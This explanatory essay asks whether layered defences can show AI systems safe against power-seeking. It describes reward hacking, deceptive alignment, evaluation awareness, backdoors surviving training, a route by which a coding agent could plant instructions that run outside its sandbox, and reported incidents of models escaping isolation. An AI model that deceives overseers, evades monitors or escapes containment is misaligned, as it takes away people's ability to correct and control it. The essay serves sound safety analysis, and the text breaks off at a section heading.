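# Can layered defences establish safety against AI systems that might seek power?

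## The basic ideas of layered defence and power-seeking

Companies that build advanced AI use several protections against misbehaviour by their own systems. They train a system to behave well, test it, monitor it while it works, restrict what it can reach and keep the means to switch it off. Engineers use the terms *layered defences* and *defence in depth* for protections arranged so that harm requires more than one of them to fail. Nuclear engineers have relied on this principle for decades. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI system might seek power over the people who run it and would then work against the protections themselves, a hazard that reactors do not present. Informed people disagree about whether layered defences could establish that such a system is safe, or only that it is less dangerous than it would be without them.

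### Agents, training and goals

An AI *agent* is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Given a task, it might run a command on a computer, read the result, choose the next command, and continue for hours without anyone approving each step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the underlying ability more strictly as agentic planning, which means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. A person who wants to be in New York does the same when they book a flight and get up early to pack.

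Today's agents are built around a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets these weights during training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Developers then fine-tune the network on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often a second network trained to imitate human raters' judgements. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this method assumes that the raters can recognise good performance and that the second network represents their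 preferences accurately.

This is why nobody can simply read the goals of such a system off its code. An engineer who opens the program finds instructions for multiplying arrays of numbers, and no line that states what the system is to aim at. Whatever aims it has lie spread through the weights, where researchers can so far read them only in part. Nor does mathematics offer an easy way round: Dung and Mai observe that neural networks are highly non-linear models of often chaotic processes, human behaviour among them, which makes their safety difficult to prove. Developers therefore infer aims from conduct, and the same conduct can fit several aims. A model that earns high scores by doing the work and a model that earns them by fooling the grader may look identical until a case arrives in which the two part company. Fooling the grader has a name, *reward hacking*, which OpenAI's *Pacing model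 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as getting high rewards in training without achieving the outcome that the developers intended. (OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT.)

In this report, a system has a "goal" if its behaviour keeps steering towards some outcome as circumstances vary. Having a goal in this sense does not imply consciousness or desire.

### Error, misuse and power-seeking

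Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent the job of keeping its pharmacy stocked. If the agent reads milligrams as grams and orders a thousand times too much of a drug, that is an ordinary error, and a more capable model would probably make fewer such errors. If an employee tells the agent to order opioids and falsify the records, that is misuse, because the system is doing what a person with bad intentions wants. But suppose the agent, which was rewarded in training for keeping supplies uninterrupted, gives itself authority over the hospital's accounts and locks out the administrator who could overrule it, although nobody asked it to and it made no arithmetic mistake. This is *power-seeking*, which means an AI system's efforts to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives.

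A system is *misaligned* when it has goals, or shows behaviour caused by goals, that its designers did not intend. The pharmacy agent is already misaligned if it has learned to suppress reports of shortages instead of preventing shortages, though it gains no power by doing so. *Deceptive alignment* occurs when a misaligned system pretends to share its overseers' goals for as long as it expects to gain by pretending. The agent would be deceptively aligned if it left the reports alone during a trial month, to avoid being caught and retrained by inspectors, and began suppressing them when the trial ended. *Disempowerment* is humanity's permanent loss of the ability to steer its own future. An example would be AI systems running the banks, power grids and armies of most countries, with nobody left who could correct them or turn them off.

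An agent that stocks a pharmacy might seek power because, on the hypothesis that Carlsmith examines, power would help it pursue its objectives more effectively, whatever they were. Money, access and continued operation are useful for nearly any task. The general thesis, which philosophers call *instrumental convergence*, is that a few means, such as resources and survival, serve very many different final goals. How far this holds for the systems that companies actually train is disputed.

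If it does hold, the hazard differs in kind from those that safety engineers usually face. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to avoid the clean-up, and certainly not with more intelligence than the people doing it. A power-seeking system could also wait to act until a backup was out of service, whereas a worn valve fails regardless of the backup's condition.

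Real behaviour does not always fit neatly into these classes. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a new model and worked to reduce its tendency to pursue the user's goal through unwanted actions it had no permission to take. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for the pause and the added safeguards, but saw the willingness to circumvent instructions to complete a task as an early form of instrumental convergence and the most classic alignment failure. On this view, minor and serious incidents may have the same cause. A less worried reader could reply that an over-eager assistant is very different from one that seeks power.

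### Slices and holes

Nuclear safety is the standard example of defence in depth. A power station must run reliably in normal operation, but as Dung and Mai note, its operators also need surveillance to detect failures and an emergency response to handle them. The physical barriers are also layered, with metal cladding around the fuel, a steel vessel around the core, and a containment building around the vessel.

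The best-known picture of layered defence is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents. Each protection, or *layer*, is a slice of cheese, and the holes in it are conditions in which that protection fails. Dung and Mai use the term *failure mode* for a condition in which a protection has a non-negligible chance of failing. If a hazard passes through a hole in the first slice, the next slice normally stops it. An accident happens only when holes line up through the whole stack. Holes can also be temporary, as when a monitoring service crashes for an hour.

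For example, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs commands on the user's own computer inside a *sandbox*, which restricts what a program can access while it runs. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a photo-sorting job in which the user might let commands read and change the pictures folder but block the network so that no command can upload the pictures. In a programming project, however, the agent can write to the project's folder, which may hold a copy of a tool that tidies code. The agent could plant malicious instructions in that tool. If the user's editor runs the tool at every save, the instructions then execute outside the sandbox, and the usual list of changed files may not show the alteration. This hole in the sandbox leads to harm only if the model is also inclined to exploit it, and preventing that inclination is the job of a different layer.

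Dung and Mai describe an older "unitary model", in which the field looked for a single, extremely dependable technique, and they argue that no technique has been shown to be that dependable. They cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which standard alignment training, including practice against adversarial prompts, failed to remove a planted "backdoor" that made the model produce undesirable behaviour whenever its prompt contained a particular trigger. Layering several imperfect techniques is the natural response, but it is less valuable to the extent that one cause can make several layers fail at once, which engineers call *common-cause failure*.

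### What each layer does

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes such a stack as a large developer now runs it. The company groups its protections into four layers, which the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists as alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with response. Evaluation is a separate gate between the stages of a model's life, since a model may advance only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

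Alignment training is the first layer, and the only one that tries to shape the system's tendencies so that it doesn't attempt to seek power. The other layers limit its opportunities to do so. Developers adjust the grading so that unsafe conduct scores badly, and train models to be honest about their own actions and limitations. They also fix flaws in the training tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI regards not rewarding reward hacks as the first line of defence. The main weakness of alignment training is that it rewards whatever looks good to the grader.

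An *evaluation* is a test of what a system can do, or tends to do, before or during its use. It doesn't stop a system from acting, but it detects faults while the developer can still retrain the model or withhold it. OpenAI reported in July that tests are most useful when they resemble real use, including the length of real tasks. It also reported that after its staff built tests from observed failures, improvement on those tests carried over to safer behaviour in production. *Evaluation awareness*, a system's recognition that it is being tested, can weaken this layer, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every test it recognises.

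*Monitoring* means checking a system's actions, and where possible its reasoning, while it works. It detects problems, but prevents harm only if someone or something acts on the alarm in time. In the arrangement OpenAI described in August 2026, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more computing power, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, staff are called in and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

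A model that writes out its intention to cheat in its *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before acting, is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. The Indian Express reports a guideline against showing this reasoning to automated graders during training, because models could learn to evade the monitors that read it.

Containment limits the damage an AI system can do by restricting what it can access, such as by running it in a sandbox or cutting its network connections. These restrictions apply whatever the system's aims, so they are valuable when nobody is sure what those aims are. Blocking safeguards act on individual requests or actions, and are often used to prevent misuse. For example, an automated classifier might block a user's request for help with a biological weapon, or stop a risky command before it runs.

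Response means stopping the system after an alarm, finding the cause and fixing the weakness that allowed it. OpenAI has built a central "Control Room" for its research systems, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The switch acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a particular experiment. If the Control Room itself fails, frontier research models also stop producing output. Researchers use *control* to mean measures intended to prevent catastrophe even if the system is misaligned, and most of these measures are forms of monitoring, containment or response.

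An incident on 20 September 2026 shows the layers at work. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent being trained on search tasks found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. Containment had failed, but monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run stopped only after two and a half hours. This slow response could have given an agent with more harmful aims time to act on them.

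### How the weight shifts from training to release

OpenAI does not lean on the same layers throughout a model's life. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments, for training and tests | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Outside isolation, on employees' practical work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
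| External deployment | With the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

Developers know least about a model during research, and OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers: sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Since July, when its models escaped isolation and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI has held that sandboxing alone will not contain highly capable models.

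When a company deploys a model internally, it deliberately removes much of the containment. Employees want a model that can use the internet, read the company's Slack messages and work on its source code, and a model with that access can harm the company directly. Before internal deployment, 日本時事新聞 reports, the model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can follow it. Some of these tests replay records of real programming work. After deployment, the monitors look especially for attempts to move data out. Public release adds users who try to make the model do harm. At that stage, OpenAI brings in outside testers for its most capable models, reserves some dangerous abilities for vetted specialists, and searches across accounts for patterns of abuse that no single conversation would reveal.

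This progression is awkward because a more useful model needs more access, which weakens containment. Safety then depends more on alignment, the layer that OpenAI would not trust on its own at the start. OpenAI answers that evidence accumulates along the way, and that it judges at each stage whether the combined protections suffice for the model's capabilities and access. That may be so, but the judgement then depends on the quality of the evidence. How much risk do the protections remove, how much *residual risk* remains with all of them in place, and what would justify calling the result safe? Other industries answer with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a safety case is still an aspiration.

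## Reducing risk, bounding risk and proving safety

A company that adds a monitor to its AI agent can truthfully say that the agent is safer than before, but that doesn't settle whether to release it. Calling the agent "safe" implies that the remaining risk is low enough, and usually that someone has good reason to think so. The table lists four claims the company might make, from weakest to strongest, where the catastrophe is disempowerment.

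| Claim | What the company asserts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | The monitor makes catastrophe less likely. | A comparison of the agent with and without the monitor |
| Risk bound | With every protection in place, the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000. | An estimate that covers all the routes to catastrophe, including those the protections miss |
| Justified confidence | The evidence entitles the company to be confident of that bound. | Evidence that would probably have come out differently if the risk were higher |
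| Conditional proof | Catastrophe is impossible under stated assumptions. | A valid deduction from those assumptions |

A risk bound can be true even if nobody is justified in asserting it. A bridge that nobody has inspected may be sound, but an owner who tells drivers so is guessing. Similarly, people who think the danger from AI is overstated may be right that the risk is tiny, even if no developer can yet show it. Conditional proof is the strongest of the four only if its assumptions hold. A company could have a flawless proof and still have little reason for confidence, because the proof doesn't show how likely its assumptions are to be true.

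### Ten times safer

Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and new protections cut this to 1 per cent. That is a large improvement, and anyone forced to choose between the two versions should take the protected one.

Whether a 1 per cent risk of disempowerment is safe is a separate question. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better civil engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. A bridge with a 1 per cent chance of collapse per decade would be 25 times safer than the 1870s bridges but more than twice as dangerous as a modern one. Its collapse would endanger only the people on or under it, whereas disempowerment would be permanent and affect everybody. A large asteroid impact is a hazard closer to that scale,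 and governments spend considerable sums studying it even though its chance in any given year is about one in a billion, ten million times lower than 1 per cent.

The risk also grows with the number of agents. If a company released ten such agents, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.6 per cent, nearly as high as the original risk.

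A sceptic who puts the initial risk at one in a million could reasonably regard extra protections that reduce it tenfold as a waste of money. So even good evidence that a layer works does not establish safety until it is combined with an estimate of the risk without the layer, which is what the worried and the unworried disagree about.

### Why uncertainty counts against safety

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "risk" in everyday speech refers rather vaguely to a situation in which something undesirable may or may not happen. Engineers often mean something narrower, such as the probability of a harm or that probability multiplied by the harm's severity. In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued that safety depends on how uncertain a risk estimate is as well as how large it is, and so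 rejected defining safety as the opposite of risk.

Two drugs might each have an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a patient, with the older drug's estimate based on two million patients and the newer one's on a computer model and fifty volunteers. Most doctors would call the older drug safer, although the estimated risks are equal. *Safety and decision-making*, also by Möller, finds the same attitude in engineering, where several important safety principles make little sense if safety means only reducing risk. A designer who makes a beam several times stronger than the expected load requires does so partly in case that expectation is wrong. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) makes the related point that designers also use such strategies against hazards to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

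A statistician might object that uncertainty about a probability should be included in the probability itself. If the 1 in 10,000 for the new drug already averages over everything that might be wrong with the model, a patient who takes it once seems to have no reason to prefer the old drug. But a health service that gives the drug to two million people may have one. It can expect about 200 deaths with the old drug, while the new one might cause none or many thousands. Published estimates also rarely average over everything that might be wrong.

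Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, observed that people often define safety indirectly, through the processes and classifications that safety engineers use. AI developers are open to the same criticism. If a company calls a model safe because it has passed each stage of the company's own review, readers learn that the review took place but still have to ask how much confidence it justifies.

### Who sets the limit and who must show it

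How much risk is acceptable depends on what people gain by accepting it, so no measurement can settle the question. A patient may sensibly choose an operation with a 5 per cent chance of death if the disease is worse, but nobody would call the operation safe. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that society should set the criteria for risk, ideally through collective deliberation. They suggest that regulators could specify a tolerable yearly frequency for accidents of a given size, with lower frequencies for larger accidents. OpenAI, by contrast, judges for itself at each stage whether its protections suffice. That arrangement has a weakness when a company would collect much of the gain and everybody would share the loss.

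Dalrymple and colleagues would place the burden of proof on developers once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability. They point out that makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already face exceptionally rigorous certification. The opposing view is that whoever alleges a danger should produce evidence for it, because nobody can rule out every imaginable disaster and requiring developers to do so would stop a great deal of useful technology.

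*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a principle behind much of the worry about AI: the worse a possible outcome, the less probable it has to be to deserve serious attention. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger before it broke apart in 1986. Like people assessing the risks of AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to give them objective probabilities. Decision makers often have to work with rough, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. One objection, known as *Pascal's mugging*, is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block anything by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the claimed probabilities, but a sceptic will want to know what the experts based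 them on before giving them weight.

Making the burden of proof depend on a system's capabilities would partly satisfy both sides. The developer of a system that sorts photographs would need to provide little evidence of safety, while a developer whose system can break into computer networks would have to show why it is safe to run, even if nobody has proved that it seeks power.

### When the argument is wrong

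Suppose that the developer accepts the burden and produces a careful analysis which puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should not simply adopt that number. The analysis gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that the analysis is sound. It might not be. Writing C for catastrophe, the probability that the reader needs is

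P(C) = P(C | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(C | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Let there be a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(C) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the claimed risk. Nearly all of it, 99.8 per cent, comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the analysis until it yields one in a billion would therefore change almost nothing. To bring the total below 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to cut the chance of a flaw from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 5,500.

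A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw in an analysis looks quite ordinary beside the error rates that Ord and colleagues found in other fields. One statistical model estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers faced the scrutiny of the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. Around 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. None of these figures transfers directly to an analysis of AI risk.

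Their main test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. People could ignore a risk that small, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind the figure is vastly larger, so the figure alone should reassure them much less than it appears to. The same holds for claims of impossibility. If a report concludes that catastrophe cannot happen, P(C | sound) is zero, but P(C) is still above zero because the argument may be unsound.

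Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could, in general, just as well lower the risk, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also address the worry that no argument could be good enough because every argument might be flawed, replying that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, both fail together in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1 in 170,000.

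In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) would prefer a single strong argument with steps that are easy to check over many fuzzy ones, at least for the claim that a superhuman AI is aligned, but concedes that the strong argument might contain an unforeseen flaw. Either approach can be less likely to fail, depending on the probabilities. Three arguments that each have a 20 per cent chance of being flawed would fail together 0.8 per cent of the time, slightly better than one argument with a 1 per cent chance, provided that any one of the three is sufficient and their flaws are independent. Their flaws are not independent if all three assume that the model is not hiding its aims, because a single false assumption would then undermine them all.

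Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations, and the argument is sound only if all three are adequate. In a forecast of an asteroid's path, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, the model lists the bodies with their positions and masses, and the calculations give the orbit. The theory behind that forecast has passed centuries of tests. AI has no comparably tested theory, and Dung and Mai note that some researchers describe the field of alignment as lacking established theories, methods and concepts. A safety analysis for an advanced agent could therefore have correct calculations and still rest on a wrong view of what training does to a system's goals.

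The 5 per cent in the example deserves as much suspicion as the one in a million. It is the risk that somebody would assign without the developer's argument. Someone who thinks that AI systems have no tendency to seek power might put it at 1 in 10,000, which makes the total only about 1 in 500,000. The formula cannot settle which figure is right, but it shows how two people may agree completely about the quality of a safety argument and still differ by a factor of several hundred about the risk, because they disagree about what happens when the argument fails.

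### What a proof would cover

Mathematical proof seems able to reduce the chance of a flaw to nearly zero. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to pursue it through a family of approaches they call *Guaranteed Safe AI*, partly because they are dissatisfied with testing. Testers can put statistical bounds on how often a system fails, but these bounds hold only if the tests resemble real use, and testers may miss the serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in great detail over several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

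The proposal has three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

For the hospital agent that keeps a pharmacy stocked, the specification might require that it never order more than a set amount of any drug and never change who controls the hospital's accounts. The world model would describe suppliers, delivery times, demand for each drug, and which commands alter which permissions. The verifier would then try to prove that no sequence of events allowed by the world model leads the agent to break either rule. A successful proof would cover every such sequence, including those no tester thought of. It would cover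 outcomes as well as outputs, because the world model connects commands with what happens after someone carries them out.

If the verifier can establish that each action the agent proposes satisfies the specification, nobody needs to understand the agent's network or be able to read its aims.

A guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability that the AI system breaks its specification, so the proposal allows for a risk bound where a full proof is out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank possible world models and specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked. The world models range from a trained simulator that nobody understands to models formally verified against the laws of physics. The specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of human judges to a complete encoding of everything that humans might want in any context.

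Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, and they have obtained guarantees that robots avoid collisions or that a drone stays within a safe region. In these cases the environment is fairly simple and the meaning of "safe" is clear. It is much harder to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but that would take a reliable way to extract a network's beliefs.

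The central objection is that the world model or the specification may be wrong, so a system can be dangerous even when the proof is valid. For example, the programming agent in the previous section could plant instructions in a tool that later ran outside its sandbox. Someone might correctly prove that the agent's commands never write outside the project folder, but the harm would come from the user's editor, which the theorem left out. Dung and Mai add that no technique can be arbitrarily reliable, because people write the safety code and physical devices run it, and both can fail.

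Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies. The first is that the world model can include uncertainty about itself. For example, if the model has at most a small chance ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, that is 99 per cent over 10,000 steps but only 37 per cent over a million, which an agent acting once a second would take in under twelve days. A guarantee that weak is of little use, though it does not mean that disaster is likely, since a wrong model need not lead to harm.

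They also argue that if an AI system is powerful enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough for a sufficiently accurate model. But the AI's success would show that the AI can predict the world, whereas the proposal ideally needs a model that people can inspect and trust. They acknowledge that for human behaviour there may be a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. To address this, they propose letting the model allow a range of human reactions and requiring safety under each. However, fewer useful actions will meet that requirement as the range widens.

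Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that others can examine and criticise them. In Ord and colleagues' terms, a machine-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation errors and lets others inspect the theory and the model, but it does not ensure that either is true.

Dung and Mai describe *Scientist AI*, a system that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would explain observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is, but would not pursue goals in the world. It might act as a guardrail for agents that other people have built. Dung and Mai caution that the proposal departs from the standard way of training leading models, and that it will take substantial experiments to learn whether the two can be combined. They also point out that companies may decline to use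 a provably safe system if it performs worse than its rivals.

### No checker for every program

Some authors argue that proof is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases this argument on Alan Turing's result about the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this correctly, in finite time, for every program and input. A problem for which no such procedure can exist is *undecidable*.

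Suppose there were a perfect harm-checker, which could determine for any program and any input whether running the program would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful act only if T stops, so we could find out whether T stops by using the harm-checker on the new program. This would work for every T and I, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

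Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds, could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that blocks the superintelligence whenever it would do harm and leaves it free otherwise.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a single checker that handles all programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which expresses doubt that anyone could confine a powerful AI, notes that the result holds only for arbitrary programs. A developer has to show that one system, chosen and built for the purpose, is safe, and undecidability does not rule that out. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it halts, yet a beginner can prove that a program halts if all it does is print one word.

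The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that is allowed to give up. Alfonseca and colleagues require one that blocks everything harmful and permits everything harmless. A cautious checker could instead block whatever it fails to prove harmless. It would never let harm through, but it would also stop many harmless actions. Programmers use tools like this every day. The compiler for the programming language Rust, for instance, rejects programs unless it can establish that they are free of certain memory errors, which excludes some programs that would have run correctly.

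Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal methods work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. That is a claim about usefulness, which mathematics doesn't settle. They also overlook the option of restricting what the system may do but not how it reasons. An AI might use any reasoning it liked to design a drug, and the checker would examine only the proposed molecule. The difficulty would then be to specify "not toxic to humans", which Dalrymple and colleagues admit cannot be deduced from physics alone because it depends on facts about human cells. This is a serious problem, but it does not arise from Turing's proof of undecidability.

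Alfonseca and colleagues concede in their closing discussion that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, yet people are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They think it is unclear whether this confidence could extend to a superintelligence, which is a much more modest claim than their title makes.

### Building the system so that it can be checked

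Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from the same mathematics and agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But one can build an unlimited number of systems with the desired property by starting with a few components that provably have it and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. They therefore argue that alignment should come from a system's architecture instead of being imposed after training.

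Melo and colleagues observe that an ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle someone could check them all. In practice there are far too many. Even 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, allow around 10³⁰¹ inputs. They therefore suggest filtering outputs instead. A judge function inspects each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a harmless default answer. This design guarantees that the combined system satisfies the judge.

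Agents complicate this because they run the network in a loop, which may never end even though each pass is finite. Melo and colleagues propose a counter or similar device that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that this only makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned, and does not make it aligned. They also identify writing the judge function as the main practical difficulty, so the filter moves the problem from the network to the judge. A filter that examines single outputs could also pass a hundred actions that are each harmless but together amount to a seizure of control.

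In a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to this proposal. He accepts that a single fixed and finite system can be checked exhaustively, but compares the task to chess, where the number of positions is finite and a correct move always exists, yet no computer could search them all. Checking one system can be intractable in the worst case, and checking all possible finite systems at once is undecidable. He therefore argues that no verification method can be fast while avoiding both false approvals and missed approvals.

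Gumbau Mezquita's more interesting result concerns systems that modify themselves. He proves that if self-modification is unrestricted, no algorithm can determine in advance, in general, whether the next version of a system will be safe, even if a developer has certified the present one. This is because remaining safe after a change is a property of what a program does, and Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, makes every such property undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. He adds that having a second AI supervise the first does not solve the problem, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would need a supervisor of its own.

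He notes that none of this implies that self-modifying systems are unsafe. His conclusion that only narrow systems can carry a lasting certificate depends partly on his definitions. He treats open-ended self-modification as part of what makes a system general, so a fixed model that could do any human job but never rewrote itself would count as narrow. A developer could also allow only modifications that arrive with a proof of safety, giving up some freedom to change in return for assurance. His argument still matters in practice because developers often replace and retrain their models, and a certificate for one version does not carry over to the next unless somebody has shown that the change preserves the certified properties.

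### The same evidence, different goals

The philosopher Marcus Arvan is similarly pessimistic, but he argues from the limits of evidence rather than from computability. He summarises his argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). One model might learn to tell humans the truth, and another to tell the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026 and to lie after that. The two behave identically until that date, so no test of their behaviour before then can distinguish them. For any set of test results, infinitely many misaligned functions fit as well as the aligned one does. Arvan holds that studying the insides of networks doesn't help, because researchers can examine only a tiny part of what a network might do. He concludes that reliable alignment is impossible, and that society must instead deter and correct misbehaving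 AI much as it does people, through police, military and social practices.

The date in his example has passed without any such seizure of power, which rules out that function but not those with later dates.

A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *do infinite alternatives make ai alignment impossible* replied that this reasoning would also show that nobody can ensure that a circuit divides numbers correctly. Yet after Intel recalled a faulty processor in 1994, it went thirty years without another major recall over a mistake in its digital design. The example is a good one because a chip also has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. Engineers can still rule out the possibility that the chip will divide correctly only until next January, because they know the circuit and can prove things about it.

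Arvan could answer that nobody designed the circuits in a neural network, which is a fair point at present. But this would show a gap in current knowledge rather than an impossibility. The weights are finite and open to inspection, and a model that will change its behaviour under some condition must contain something that detects that condition. It is uncertain whether researchers will learn to find it. Arvan's own remedy, deterrence, also depends on the kind of inference he rejects, because it works only if a system's past conduct is some guide to how it will respond to the threat of punishment.

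His example still shows an important difference between AI systems and chips. Scientists normally dismiss hypotheses such as "bread nourishes people until next Tuesday" because nothing would make them true. But a deceptively aligned system would have a reason to behave well for a time, so good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence for a capable AI than for a chip or bread. How much weaker depends on how likely deceptive alignment is to arise.

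## The power-seeking argument and the premises that matter most

Deceptive alignment is one possible step in a longer argument about power-seeking. Carlsmith set out the argument in 2021 as six premises, which together imply that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He gave each premise a *credence*, which is how probable he thinks it is. Each credence after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them are true. The labels in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), by a philosopher who rejects the argument.

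| Premise | What it asserts | Credence | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would bring them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
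| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss will drastically reduce the value of the future open to humanity. | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, but did not change his probabilities for the six premises. He had always been unsure of them. When he used low and high guesses for every premise, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent partly with his mood.

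### What the middle premises turn on

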